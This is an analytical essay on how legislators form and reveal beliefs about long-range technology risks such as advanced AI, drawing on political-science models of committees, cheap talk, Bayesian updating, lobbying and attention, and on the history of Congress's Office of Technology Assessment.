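# How lawmakers form beliefs about long-range technology risks, and what that predicts for AI policy

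## What a lawmaker's belief is and how it can be observed

Elected lawmakers decide how governments treat technologies whose worst effects may be decades away, and they learn most of what they know about those technologies second-hand, from staff, expert witnesses, advisory bodies, think tanks, colleagues and the news. In September 2026, dozens of members of the US Congress called for urgent action on AI after researchers from the AI company Anthropic warned that AI could end humanity within a decade. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes an unnamed senior Democrat who said of the best-known person giving the warnings, "I think he's wrong."

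Public calls of this kind are easy to count. It is much harder to find out whether the lawmakers who made them had come to believe the warning, and how many of their colleagues privately agreed with the dissenter. A forecast of how legislators will treat AI in five years depends a good deal on both.

### Belief, position and attention

A lawmaker's belief is what he or she privately takes to be true or likely, and researchers almost never observe it directly. A position is what a lawmaker says, signs, sponsors or votes for in public. The political scientist David Mayhew defined position taking in 1974 as "the public enunciation of a judgmental statement" on anything political actors might care about. Highton and Rocca (2005), in *Beyond the Roll-Call Arena*, start from that definition and quote Mayhew's reason for thinking position taking important, which is that politicians "often get rewarded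 for taking positions rather than achieving effects". Attention is the time and staff effort that a lawmaker or committee gives to an issue. Attention is always scarce, and Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *The Politics of Attention*, used fifty years of data to study how policymakers choose among pressing problems.

A hypothetical second-term House member from a closely divided district has read a little about advanced AI and privately thinks there is perhaps a one in ten chance that it will cause a catastrophe within thirty years. In public she talks about the new data centre in her district and its effect on electricity bills, because voters ask her about that. Her technology aide spends a few hours a week on AI, nearly all of them on the data centre. A researcher who relied on her speeches would conclude that she is unworried. Then a warning about AI fills the news, a colleague circulates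 a letter demanding action, and she signs it between two votes. Her position has changed overnight and she has given the issue about five more minutes of attention, but she still believes the chance of catastrophe is one in ten. The same researcher, now relying on the letter, would wrongly record a change in her belief.

Some lawmakers who worry about a risk avoid raising it in public. *How Members of Parliament understand and respond to climate change* draws on anonymous interviews in 2016 with 14 current and former members of the UK Parliament (MPs). One MP had thought hard about climate change and pushed for policies that would cut emissions, but left climate out of the arguments for them. This MP had recently argued for better public transport without mentioning carbon, expecting colleagues to roll their eyes. Another called speaking out on climate a "career-limiting move". Green Alliance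 (2017), an environmental think tank for which the interviewer had run workshops, described an MP who was very concerned in private but had deliberately chosen not to draw attention to the issue.

The interviews are better evidence of what MPs believe than speeches are, but they have their own flaws. Most of the MPs already knew the interviewer as someone who worked on environmental policy, and may have exaggerated their concern. The interviewer approached no known climate sceptics, and merged the 14 conversations into four composite characters to protect identities, so readers cannot follow any one MP's view from start to finish.

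The anonymous Democrat of September 2026 thought the warning was wrong but still supported a new committee on AI, and thought it "would be a waste" to have staff learn about AI in depth when that committee could do the work. A count of the committee's supporters would therefore have included someone who didn't believe the warning.

Attention to a risk can also rise before lawmakers believe it is serious. Ban, Park and You, in *Hearings on the Hill*, found that the word "coronavirus" was mentioned in two congressional hearings in the whole of 2019, five in January 2020, 39 in February and more than 50 in the first two weeks of March. Yet by their account, Congress still did not believe in early March that the virus posed a high risk to the United States, and members were looking into it because they did not know how serious the risk was.

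### Accuracy and durability

Accuracy is how closely a belief matches the best available standard, which depends on the question. Tests of accuracy are clearest when researchers can check a belief directly against facts. Broockman and Skovron, in *What Politicians Believe About Their Constituents*, compared state legislators' estimates of opinion in their districts with actual opinion there. The typical conservative legislator overestimated the district's conservatism by 20 percentage points, and the typical liberal overestimated it by about five. Many legislators did badly even though their jobs depend on knowing what their constituents think.

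Other beliefs can be checked only against later events. At a hearing on 3 March 2020, Senator Lamar Alexander, who chaired the Senate's health committee, said he believed that "most people in the United States are at low risk" from the coronavirus. Within weeks that looked badly wrong. Judging a belief by its outcome can be too harsh, though, because the belief may have matched the best information of its day, and neither outcome would disprove a forecast of "one in ten". Alexander's remark was also, strictly, a position, since he made it in public as chairman and may have wanted to calm people.

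When nobody yet knows the outcome, a lawmaker's belief can be tested against what informed people think and how much they disagree. Suppose specialists put the chance of some catastrophe anywhere between 1% and 30%. A lawmaker who is sure that it will happen, or sure that it can't, has gone beyond what the specialists' answers support, but almost everyone in between passes. The more the experts disagree, the less this test can rule out. It also inherits any mistakes the experts share, and somebody has to decide who counts as an expert.

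Durability is how long a belief or position survives new events, turnover of members and pressure from party leaders. Positions can change a lot while beliefs stay the same. According to Lancaster University's *Lancaster research shows UK politicians shifting from ‘stealth’ to ‘pragmatism’ on climate*, Rebecca Willis and Steve Westlake interviewed 15 sitting MPs and found that politicians' handling of climate change moved from quiet support to a more open approach between 2018 and 2023. Some of those MPs may have been just as worried in 2018.

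Pressure from voters can also change a lawmaker's stated view. In a survey experiment with Belgian members of parliament, Sevenans found that politicians who learned that most of their voters disagreed with them shifted their stated positions towards those of the voters. Sevenans interprets this as a real change of opinion, like that of citizens who learn where their party stands. That may be right, but a survey answer cannot show whether the private view also changed.

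Long-range technology risks are possible harms that are uncertain and may arrive only after several elections. Beliefs about them are hard to judge by accuracy or durability because feedback is slow. A member who misjudges the cost of a farm bill will hear about it within a year or two, but one who misjudges what AI will do by 2045 will probably have left office before anyone can tell. The main yardstick is therefore the spread of expert opinion, even though it is the weakest.

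Long-range risks also usually lack a group of voters who have already been harmed and want something done. Nearly all the MPs in the 2016 interviews said that constituents never asked them about climate change, even though it was already well under way, and one had "knocked on thousands of doors" without having a conversation about it. A danger from machines that nobody has yet built has even fewer voters behind it. The same MP pointed out that politicians like campaigns they can win and announce in a press release, and no one will ever announce that climate change is fixed.

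Terms of office are also short. MPs face the voters at least every five years and members of the US House every two. A politician who works on a distant risk puts in the effort now, but a successor gets any benefit.

Without feedback, a lawmaker's mistaken belief about a long-range technology risk can last a whole career, and a well-founded worry can fade once the news moves on. So how long a belief has lasted is weak evidence of whether it is right.

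### How Congress takes in information

Congress consists of the House of Representatives, whose 435 voting members all stand for election every two years, and the Senate, whose 100 members serve six-year terms. Both chambers divide their work by subject among committees, which examine most bills before the full chamber votes. A member of the majority party chairs each committee, and the minority's senior member is its "ranking member" (the anonymous Democrat was one). A chamber can also create a select committee for a single subject, as some members proposed for AI, though members of existing committees tend to resent losing jurisdiction.

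Committees gather information through public hearings, where invited witnesses testify and answer questions. Ban and colleagues write that hearings give members knowledge they lack and, because they are public, let a committee control how the issue is presented. Both functions were visible in September 2023, when Senator Richard Blumenthal, chairing a subcommittee hearing on AI, told witnesses that he could trace proposals in his planned legislation to specific comments by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and others who had testified.

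Petersen (2023), in *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*, counted House staff from telephone directories. A House member's personal office has about 15 aides, roughly eight in Washington and the others in the district, who answer constituents and handle the press as well as following policy. Committee staff do more of the legislative and investigative work, but their number in the House fell from 1,891 in 1977 to 1,170 in 2023. Most of that drop came in 1995, when Congress also closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which wrote studies of new technologies for lawmakers.

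The aides who remain are often new to the work. The *Congressional Capacity Brief* reports that roughly a third of legislative staff have not yet served through one full two-year Congress, and that longer-serving staff know measurably more about important policy topics. This matters a good deal for durability, because much of what an office knows about a technical subject may be known by only one aide and lost when that aide leaves.

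Members can also turn to Congress's nonpartisan support agencies. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions and writes background reports, and the Government Accountability Office audits federal programmes. The Partnership for Public Service notes that staffing at both has declined over four decades. Access to their expertise may have improved recently. *State of the Congress 2024* (Goldschmidt, 2024) reports that the share of senior aides "very satisfied" with access to nonpartisan expertise inside the legislative branch rose by 20 percentage points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. However, only 138 of about 2,700 invited aides answered in 2023, and 81% of those with an opinion felt overwhelmed by their jobs.

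Expertise helps only if somebody has time to absorb it. *Life in Congress* (2013), by the Congressional Management Foundation and SHRM, surveyed 25 House members about their working weeks. They reported working about 70 hours a week when the House was in session and spending 35% of their time in Washington, or roughly 25 to 30 hours, on legislation and policy. That time included floor votes, committee sessions and meetings with staff, on every subject Congress deals with. In their districts, the policy share fell to 12%. The sample is small, but an earlier survey of senior staff by the same foundation, reproduced in Brookings' *Congress has a capacity problem*, gave a similar picture. In that survey, 6% were very satisfied that members had adequate time and resources to understand and deliberate policy, and 62% were dissatisfied. With so little time, a member will usually base their view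 of a distant technology on a few conversations and a memo.

### Evidence that stands in for belief

Since belief itself stays out of sight, researchers work from things that members and their offices do where someone can record them.

| Evidence | What it measures | Distance from belief |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous interviews | What a member tells a researcher in confidence | Near, though the member chooses what to tell and few agree to talk |
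| Survey answers | What a member, or an aide answering for the member, puts on a form | Near if the member answers in private; few do |
| Public statements | Position | Far; the audience shapes the words, and silence is hard to read |
| Signatures on letters and bills | Position, at little cost in time | Far; a request from a colleague may be enough |
| Votes | Position on a whole bill, under pressure from party and voters | Far; one vote covers many clauses |
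| Citations of research | Which sources a speaker names in support of a point | Far; the speaker may have decided first and looked for support later |
| Invitations to testify | Whom a committee, and above all its chair, wants heard | Very far; an invitation does not show that anyone was persuaded |
| Link clicks | That somebody in the office opened a page | Very far; a moment's attention, often an aide's |

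Even votes, which look like the firmest evidence in the table because they have consequences, may not show what a lawmaker believes. *Position-Taking and Electoral Accountability in the U.S. House of Representatives* (Carson and Bovitz, 2006) treats a roll-call vote as one more public stance that members choose with re-election in mind. Signing a letter requires even less of a member than voting, because it takes a minute and commits them to no particular law. Solender (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on a letter that urged the Speaker of the House to cancel a recess over the dangers of AI.

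Silence is just as hard to interpret. *What Washington Says About AGI*, an online post about artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people at most tasks), used one AI model to search for every member's public statements on AI and another to score them. The search found no substantial quotations from 151 members. Some of them had presumably never thought about the subject, while others may have held firm views and seen no gain in airing them. A reader who worked in policy commented that the scores showed what members had said, not what they believed, and advised checking statements against votes. That is sensible advice for catching insincerity, but a vote is also a position a member takes, and it may not match the member's belief either.

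Lawmakers' public statements probably understate their worry about an unfashionable risk, as the British MPs' statements did, and overstate it once the risk is in the headlines and colleagues are signing letters. A confidential survey avoids some of that pressure but reaches few members. Only 25 of 194 replied to the one about their working weeks. A change that shows up in private answers, staff time and votes is therefore much better evidence of a change in belief than a large jump in any one of them. A stance is also better evidence of belief when a lawmaker holds it despite colleagues' disapproval. An MP who keeps raising climate change while colleagues call him a "freak" is probably saying what he thinks, but we learn much less about the beliefs of the fortieth person to sign a letter.

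## What theory predicts about how legislators learn

Researchers rarely see what lawmakers believe, so much of what researchers think about how lawmakers learn comes from models of what a sensible but busy legislator would do. These models were not designed for risks decades away, but they have fairly clear implications for such risks, some of which conflict.

### Committees that learn for the chamber

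Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, asked when leaving a subject to one committee makes the rest of the chamber better informed. In their model, a chamber must choose a policy without knowing its consequences. One of its committees can find out, but doing so takes effort. Other members can see whether the committee investigated, but not what it learned. The committee then proposes a bill, and the chamber decides what to do with it.

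When the committee and the chamber want different outcomes, other members suspect the committee of slanting its bill, and they rewrite it on the floor. A committee that expects this has little reason to become expert, so the chamber legislates without that expertise. One remedy is for the chamber to give up its right to amend and choose only between the committee's bill and the status quo. Gilligan and Krehbiel were trying to explain why the House had so often agreed to restrictions like this since the 1870s. They found that a majority gains from the restriction as long as the committee's preferences are not extremely different from its own and expertise does not take too many resources to acquire. With or without the restriction, a committee is more likely to become expert as its preferences approach the chamber's.

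Krehbiel's *Information and Legislative Organization* later built a general theory of Congress on this idea, challenging the common view that members organise themselves mainly to trade favours. A laboratory test by Battaglini, Lai, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, broadly supported the theory. Participants playing biased committee members still passed on enough information to improve the group's decision, though they passed on less when their biases were more extreme. In the experiment, however, somebody already had the information, which is the assumption most in doubt for distant risks.

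A committee studies a subject because it expects to shape a law, so it has less reason to study a danger that may be thirty years away and is seldom the subject of a bill. Expertise has probably also become harder to acquire, because House committees have lost more than a third of their staff since 1977. If members join a technology committee because they like technology, or because the industry employs their constituents, colleagues have good reason to discount the committee's view when it plays down a risk. They should take its warnings much more seriously, because they would expect such members to be reluctant to give them.

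### What a biased adviser can get across

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied advice from someone with an agenda. The adviser knows something the listener does not, and sends a message that costs nothing and that the listener cannot check, which economists call "cheap talk". Crawford and Sobel proved that the adviser will report only which of several ranges the truth falls in, never the exact truth. They also showed, under further assumptions, that advice becomes more useful as the two people's aims converge. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, found and fixed mistakes in the proof, and the theorem still holds.

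In the standard example, a risk's severity is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The lawmaker wants rules exactly as strict as the severity calls for. The adviser, perhaps a campaigner, wants them stricter by a fixed amount b, and both of them know it. If the adviser named a number and the lawmaker believed it, the adviser would do best to add b to the true severity. The lawmaker would learn to subtract b, the adviser would add more, and soon the lawmaker could learn nothing from the adviser's numbers.

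Ranges hold up better, because an adviser who exaggerates has to jump all the way into the next range, and that may be further than even the adviser wants to go. For the system to be stable, an adviser who finds the severity exactly on the border between two ranges must be indifferent between the lawmaker's responses to them. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, set out the algebra for the case where both people's losses grow with the square of the distance from what they want. Each range has to be longer by 4b than the one below it. If the lowest range has length L, then N ranges have a total length of NL + 2bN(N − 1). That total must equal 1 and L must be more than zero, so an adviser can send N different messages only if

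2bN(N − 1) < 1.

With a bias of 0.05, the left-hand side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the adviser can send at most three different messages. With a bias of 0.3, it is 1.2 for two messages, so the adviser sends the same message whatever they know, and the lawmaker learns nothing from it.

The three messages in the milder case cover severities from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47, and from 0.47 to 1. So when the campaigner calls a risk low, the lawmaker learns a lot, but "high" could mean almost anything in the upper half of the scale. The advice still removes about 80% of the lawmaker's expected squared error, so a slightly biased adviser is well worth hearing. A company that wants rules looser by 0.05 does the opposite, giving vague reassurances and precise alarms. Lawmakers should learn most when campaigners are relaxed or companies are worried, each of which happens only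 13% of the time in this example.

The model assumes that the lawmaker knows the adviser's bias, which is probably its weakest part when the subject is advanced AI. A researcher at an AI company who warns about AI may be frightened or may want rules that hamper the company's competitors, and a member of Congress will find it hard to tell which. The model also leaves out evidence that the lawmaker can check, which would let even a very biased adviser prove a point.

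An adviser who always wants the same thing can still be useful by making comparisons. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, gives the example of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller wants a sale, so the buyer learns nothing from praise for either good on its own. But the seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and telling the buyer raises the chance of a sale from a half to two-thirds. Similarly, a campaigner who would always ask for more safety spending may be believable about which of two dangers is worse.

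Public information can make private advice less credible. Jain and Roy describe a regional manager who always wants somewhat more factory capacity than headquarters does, and much more when demand looks strong. After an optimistic forecast, headquarters has more reason to doubt her account of local conditions, even though the forecast isn't about those conditions. By the same logic, a widely reported forecast of rapid AI progress could give companies and campaigners more to gain or lose from policy, and so make both less believable on technical details that only they know.

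### How far a warning should move a lawmaker

Bayes' rule specifies how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose a lawmaker thinks there is a 5% chance that a new technology carries a serious long-range risk. An impartial expert warns 80% of the time when such a risk is real and 20% when it is not. Of 10,000 technologies like this one, 500 carry the risk, and the expert warns about 400 of them. The expert also warns about 1,900 of the 9,500 without the risk. So 400 of the 2,300 warnings are correct, and after hearing one the lawmaker should raise the estimate from 5% to about 17%.

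An advocate warns 95% of the time when the risk is real and 85% of the time when it is not. Out of the same 10,000 technologies, this produces 475 correct warnings and 8,075 false ones, so a warning raises the lawmaker's estimate that the risk is real only from 5% to 5.6%. The advocate may be sincere, but the lawmaker would very likely have heard the warning even if the risk were not real.

Several experts can move the estimate much further if they reached their views separately. Each independent warning from an impartial expert multiplies the odds by four (80 divided by 20). The lawmaker starts at odds of 1 to 19, so four warnings raise the odds to 256 to 19, or a probability of 93%. If the four experts are all repeating one report, their warnings count as one, and the estimate should stay at 17%.

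| What the lawmaker hears | Estimate afterwards, starting from 5% |
|---|---|
| A warning from one impartial expert | 17% |
| A warning from one advocate | 5.6% |
| The same advocate declining to warn | 1.7% |
| A warning from a company witness who warns 15% of the time if the risk is real and 5% if not | 14% |
| Warnings from two independent impartial experts | 46% |
| Warnings from four independent impartial experts | 93% |
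| Warnings from four experts who repeat one report | 17% |

The starting belief matters as much as the evidence. A colleague who began with a probability of one in a thousand and heard the same four independent experts should end at about 20%. Two lawmakers can therefore reason correctly from the same hearing and still disagree widely, so disagreement after a briefing doesn't show that either of them ignored it.

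In practice, lawmakers don't know the 80% and 20% figures. People can check a weather forecaster's record against the weather, but no one has a record of forecasting catastrophes from advanced AI. The independence of witnesses is just as hard to judge. Witnesses who work in different places may have drawn on the same survey or the same few researchers, and a lawmaker who counts them as separate can reach 93% when the evidence supports only 17%.

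### Trusted colleagues and friendly lobbyists

Most lawmakers ask a colleague rather than do anything like this calculation. Cue-taking means adopting the view of a trusted colleague or party leader instead of studying the question, and the classic account of it is Kingdon's *Congressmen's Voting Decisions*. In 1969, Kingdon interviewed a random sample of House members, balanced by party group and length of service (data archived as *Congressmen's Voting Decisions, 1969*; Kingdon 2014). Kingdon asked them to retrace one particular decision, at the time of the vote or within a few days, rather than describe how they make up their minds in general. Fellow members were one of the strongest influences. Members usually consulted colleagues who knew the bill, often from the committee that had handled it, and who generally shared their outlook.

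Relying on a like-minded colleague is a reasonable use of a legislator's time. Such a colleague has little reason to mislead, so the advice can be more precise than a stranger's, as Crawford and Sobel's model implies. But members who follow a colleague also copy that colleague's mistakes. If forty members follow one colleague who has read one report, their forty votes reflect a single judgement, and a member who is reassured by the other thirty-nine is counting the same evidence repeatedly.

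Cue-taking is hard to prove, since like-minded members would often vote the same way without talking to each other. Fong (2020) tackles this problem in *Expertise, Networks, and Influence in Congress*. If cue-taking does happen, early specialists ought to have a great deal of influence over how Congress sees a new technology, because a handful of members will have read about it before anyone else has a view, and their colleagues will turn to them. If members of the two parties don't trust the same specialists, positions can polarise before most members have looked at any evidence.

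Studies going back to the 1960s found that lobbyists spent most of their effort on legislators who already agreed with them, which is puzzling if the aim is to change minds. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) concluded that lobbyists usually aim to help these allies rather than persuade them. Lobbyists add to an office's scarce time and information with research, draft speeches and news of how colleagues plan to vote, so the office can do more of what it already wanted to do.

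Suppose an office spends four of its 40 weekly policy hours on AI, and an advocacy group's ready-made briefing saves it ten hours. If the office divides its time in the same proportions as before, AI gets only one of those ten hours. An office that already gave AI 20 hours would give it five more. So the group does best by helping its keenest allies. The help works better if it also draws in the office's own staff, as when the group suggests an amendment that an aide has to drop other work to develop. Hall and Deardorff compare this kind of help to a matching grant.

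The theory of lobbying as legislative subsidy predicts that lobbyists will help their strongest allies most, especially those with the power to get things done, such as committee leaders. It predicts that they will leave opponents alone and seldom lobby uncommitted members. It also explains why research groups with no money to donate and no voters behind them still get into congressional offices, which theories of lobbying as vote-buying cannot explain. Members let these groups in because their research is useful.

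Hall and Deardorff do expect persuasion when a member cares little about the issue, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt. Most members probably care little about long-range technology risks, but votes on them are rare and close votes are rarer. The model implies that until a close vote approaches, advocates will concentrate on a few sympathisers. Congress would then have some well-briefed champions and hundreds of members who have heard almost nothing about the risk.

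### Whether expertise informs lawmakers or arms their allies

In Gilligan and Krehbiel's account, expertise changes what the chamber thinks a policy will do, while in Hall and Deardorff's it mostly changes how hard already convinced members work. If Hall and Deardorff are right, a large increase in expert briefings about AI would produce more bills and speeches from the same people without changing other members' beliefs.

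Whom lobbyists meet is only limited evidence of whether they change legislators' beliefs. Hall and Deardorff count the lobbying of allies against theories of persuasion, since existing models implied that lobbyists should concentrate on undecided legislators. But Crawford and Sobel's result also gives advisers a reason to seek out allies, who are more likely to believe them. An expert who meets only with sympathetic members could therefore be informing them, helping them pursue goals they already share, or both.

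A better test is to give allies evidence that weakens their case. Suppose a group that worries about AI finds that one of its main arguments is weaker than it had thought, and tells the offices it usually helps. Members who were using the group's research to learn should lower their private estimate of the risk, and perhaps put less work into the issue. Members who were using it to argue for positions they already held would ignore the finding. Researchers could also give the same briefing to randomly chosen supporters, opponents and uncommitted members, and measure private estimates and staff time separately. If expertise informs members, their estimates should change, most of all among those who were unsure. The subsidy model implies that only staff time would change, and only among supporters.

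*How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, found that committees invite think tanks and universities at higher rates when a hearing has no bill attached, and unions and trade associations at higher rates when it has one. This fits the idea that committees learn first and build a case later. The evidence is only suggestive, because the chair controls the invitations and may have made up their mind about the risk long before exploring what to do about it.

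Both accounts are probably right at different times. Before a technology becomes a party issue, few members have a position to defend, so an expert's warning has the best chance of changing a member's beliefs. Lobbyists also have the least reason to approach uncommitted members during this period.

### Attention that stays flat and then jumps

The models so far assume that everyone is paying attention. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, argue that scarce attention leads to what they call disproportionate information processing. Signals about a problem pile up with almost no response until a crisis or a run of headlines pushes it to the top of the list, and then the response is sudden and large. In a later book, quoted on the web page *Cognitive Limitations*, they wrote that people "underattend to issues below some cognitive threshold of urgency" and then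 react in alarm to something that may have been there for a long time. They did not think that better people would avoid this.

Suppose that the four independent experts in the earlier example give their warnings two years apart. A lawmaker who listens to each of them raises their estimate from 5% to 17%, then to 46%, 77% and 93%. A busy colleague stays at 5% for six years, hears about all four warnings in the week that the last one makes the news, and goes to 93% in a few days. Both have reached the right answer, but to an outsider the first looks thoughtful and the second looks panicked.

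The colleague is more likely to go wrong, though. Somebody who has followed an issue for years may notice that all the experts are citing the same report, and stop at 17%, but somebody catching up in a week probably won't. A surge of concern in Congress may therefore mean that members have absorbed good evidence or that they have counted one piece of evidence many times, and the size of the surge isn't enough to tell which.

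Institutions make the jumps bigger. One member can give a speech, but a law needs the support of committees, both chambers and usually the president, so more pressure has to build before policy changes. Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003), in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, call this resistance friction. They compared 15 datasets, including US government budgets, election results and stock prices. All of them showed many tiny changes and more very large ones than a bell curve would produce, and the pattern was stronger where it was harder to act. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, found that friction also increased at later stages of policymaking in the United States, Belgium and Denmark.

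Sudden changes in policy could reflect problems that arrive suddenly, but this is less likely to be the whole explanation because hearings and budgets respond to the same problems and differ in how suddenly they change. None of these data measure beliefs. They are consistent both with lawmakers who change their minds gradually but can act only in bursts and with lawmakers who pay no attention until they have to.

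For a long-range technology risk, the theory implies years of very little activity followed by a rush out of proportion to whatever set it off. Attention to the risk should then fall when another problem displaces it, because members can still follow only a limited number of issues. Members who form a new belief during the rush may keep it, but few will be checking whether it still fits the evidence.

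### Voters who reward relief more than preparation

A lawmaker might learn all of this correctly and still do nothing, for fear that voters won't reward them for preventing a disaster. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether voters do, using American data on natural disasters, government spending and election returns. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

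Short terms of office can't fully explain such neglect. A House member with a 90% chance of winning each election has about a 35% chance of still being in office after twenty years. Even if the whole $15 benefit of each dollar spent arrived only then, the member could expect, on average, to take credit for about $5 of prevented damage per dollar. A selfish politician should accept that trade if voters gave credit for prevented damage, but according to Healy and Malhotra's results, they don't.

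If concern about a distant risk wins no votes, members should have less reason to learn about it as well as to act on it, and committees should have less reason to build the expertise that Gilligan and Krehbiel describe.

Politicians may also be wrong about what voters want. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, drawing on a 2022 article by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, argues that the public is more interested in preparedness than legislators typically think. That would fit the large errors state legislators make about opinion in their own districts. It doesn't necessarily contradict the election results, because voters can sincerely favour preparation when asked and still vote without noticing whether it happened.

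Elected governments sometimes impose costs on current voters for benefits that are decades away. The political scientist Alan Jacobs found examples of this in *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), which compares pension policy in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. In the late 1990s, Canada sharply raised pension contributions to build up a fund for later retirees. Jacobs argues that politicians make such investments when they feel electorally safe, expect the investment to benefit society, and have institutions that let them override the groups who would bear the cost.

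Pensions are a favourable case for long-term policy because actuaries can calculate roughly when a fund will run out, and the future pensioners are already paying in. Forecasts about advanced AI are much less certain, and experts disagree about them far more than actuaries do about pensions. Even a legislator in a safe seat has no reason to impose costs if they doubt the forecast, and one who believes it may not dare to after winning by a few hundred votes.

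## The Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 to 1995

Committees have little reason to study a danger that may be thirty years away, so a legislature that wants such studies has to pay somebody else to do them. Congress tried this for more than twenty years with OTA, whose assessments described a technology's likely effects and what lawmakers could do about them. Its reports are now old enough to compare with what happened.

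### Why Congress wanted its own experts

In the 1960s, members of Congress voted on space flight, nuclear power and missile defence with little technical advice except from the agencies that wanted the money. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees too often depended on "the very scientists who will spend the money" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, 2020). These advisers had a stake in the decision, and the committees had little way to check their claims.

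Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired a House science subcommittee, first proposed a technology assessment agency in 1967. In *Science and Congress*, Keiper (2005) traces the idea to environmental worries of the 1960s but argues that Congress finally acted because it mistrusted the president. The Johnson administration had misled Congress about Vietnam, and relations with Richard Nixon were getting worse. In the 1972 debate, Republican Chuck Mosher told the House that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies".

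In 1972, Congress gave OTA the job of providing early indications of the good and bad effects of new technologies. Sceptics joked about an "Office of Technology Harassment". The management writer Peter Drucker predicted a fiasco, and opponents like him argued that nobody can know the long-term effects of a new technology.

OTA's early work did little to test that objection. In 1975 the outgoing chairman of its advisory council complained that the agency was concentrating on immediate problems and neglecting slower effects. Russell Peterson, who became director in early 1978, consulted more than 5,000 outsiders and drew up a list of large, forward-looking subjects. Senator Orrin Hatch, who sat on OTA's board, objected to a proposed study of population growth that discussed contraception, and Peterson resigned about a year after he started. According to Keiper, the mature agency seldom speculated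 about the far future because Congress controlled it closely and mostly wanted help with questions it was already considering.

### From a request to a report

OTA could begin a study only if a committee chair, OTA's governing board or its director (after consulting the board) asked for one. When a chair asked, OTA also required the committee's senior minority member to agree. The board then had to approve the project. The board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party, and its chairmanship alternated between the two chambers.

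OTA's largest study of missile defence went through most of the usual steps, but it began unusually, with an order that Congress wrote into a spending law in December 1985. In March 1983 President Reagan had called for research that would eventually remove the threat of nuclear missiles. The Pentagon then set up the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, to study ways of destroying Soviet missiles from space and from the ground. Congress wanted to know whether such a defence was technically feasible, whether it could survive an attack on itself, and whether anyone could write the software.

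An advisory panel of 18 people helped OTA's staff. It included vice presidents of the defence contractors Hughes Aircraft and McDonnell Douglas, scientists from the nuclear weapons laboratories, and well-known critics of SDI such as the physicist Richard Garwin and the computer scientist David Parnas. The SDI programme's chief scientist attended as an observer. In January 1987 OTA held one workshop on how the Soviet Union might respond and another on software. OTA alone took responsibility for the result, so panel members did not have to agree with it, and the staff could describe disagreements without finding wording that everyone would sign.

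Congress received a classified version of the Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) at the end of August 1987, twenty months after requesting the report. OTA and the Defense Department then argued for months about what the public could read. The public version appeared in May 1988 without its last three chapters, which dealt with ways of defeating the missile defence. OTA complained in the preface that the department was stifling public debate.

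The published report gave Congress five options. Members could accept the programme's plan to decide on a first system in the early 1990s, immediately start building whatever was available, or wait until research showed that the more advanced later systems would work. They could also return to the modest research of the years before 1983, with or without extra work on protecting missile silos. OTA described how the programme's officials, people who valued the research for other reasons, and outright sceptics would each interpret the same technical problems, but it did not recommend an option.

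This reticence annoyed some members. One leading congressman complained to the *New York Times* that Congress needed "clear strategic advice" instead of a list of options.

Few members had time for a long report, so OTA gave briefings in person, printed short summaries separately, and wrote one-page versions for members. According to Keiper, a representative asked whether the single page could be double-spaced. A senator asked the director, Jack Gibbons, whether it would fit on an index card.

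OTA's budget grew from $2 million in 1974, its first budget year, to $21.3 million in 1995. Congress capped the permanent staff at 143 for most of the final decade, but OTA also used contractors and about 2,000 outside experts a year. In its mature years it published 20 to 30 reports annually, each costing roughly half a million dollars. Over its lifetime it produced about 750 publications, including background papers and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments.

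### Serving both parties

Bimber argues in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* that whether experts end up telling politicians what they want to hear depends on the institution they work for. An adviser to a president serves one person and gains by being useful to that person's cause. An agency that works for Congress serves members of rival parties, any of whom may control its budget after the next election, so it does better by avoiding sides, even if its staff have strong opinions.

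OTA's early history fits this argument. Board members at first placed their own aides in the agency, and many of Senator Edward Kennedy's colleagues thought he was running it. Daddario, its first director, resigned in 1977. That same year, a Republican left the board, calling the agency Kennedy's "one-man operation", and a prominent Democrat on the board accused Kennedy of using it for personal purposes. Peterson took over as director on the condition that he could hire and fire staff. One senator privately threatened to halve OTA's budget if he ended the placement of aides, but Peterson ended it anyway. OTA's reputation recovered under his successor, Gibbons.

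An agency can stay neutral on policy more easily than on facts. OTA could offer five options on missile defence without favouring any, but a finding that the software would probably work, or that it probably wouldn't, would help one side, however carefully the agency reached it.

In *The Fate of Policy Analysis in Congressional Decision Making* (1985), the political scientist David Whiteman distinguished three ways that committees use analysis. In substantive use, analysis helps a committee decide what it wants. In elaborative use, a committee that has already chosen a direction uses analysis to fill in the details. In strategic use, a committee cites analysis to defend a view it already holds.

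OTA's work includes likely examples of each. In 1983 OTA reviewed the research on lie detectors for a congressional committee and found no scientific case for using them to screen staff. In 1988 Congress passed strict limits on their use by employers. In 1994 OTA examined a plan to spend more than $1 billion on new computers for the Social Security Administration. It judged the upgrade sound but found that the agency had thought too little about how it would use the computers. Congress used OTA's options to save several hundred million dollars. Democrats who already disliked the missile defence programme quoted OTA against it.

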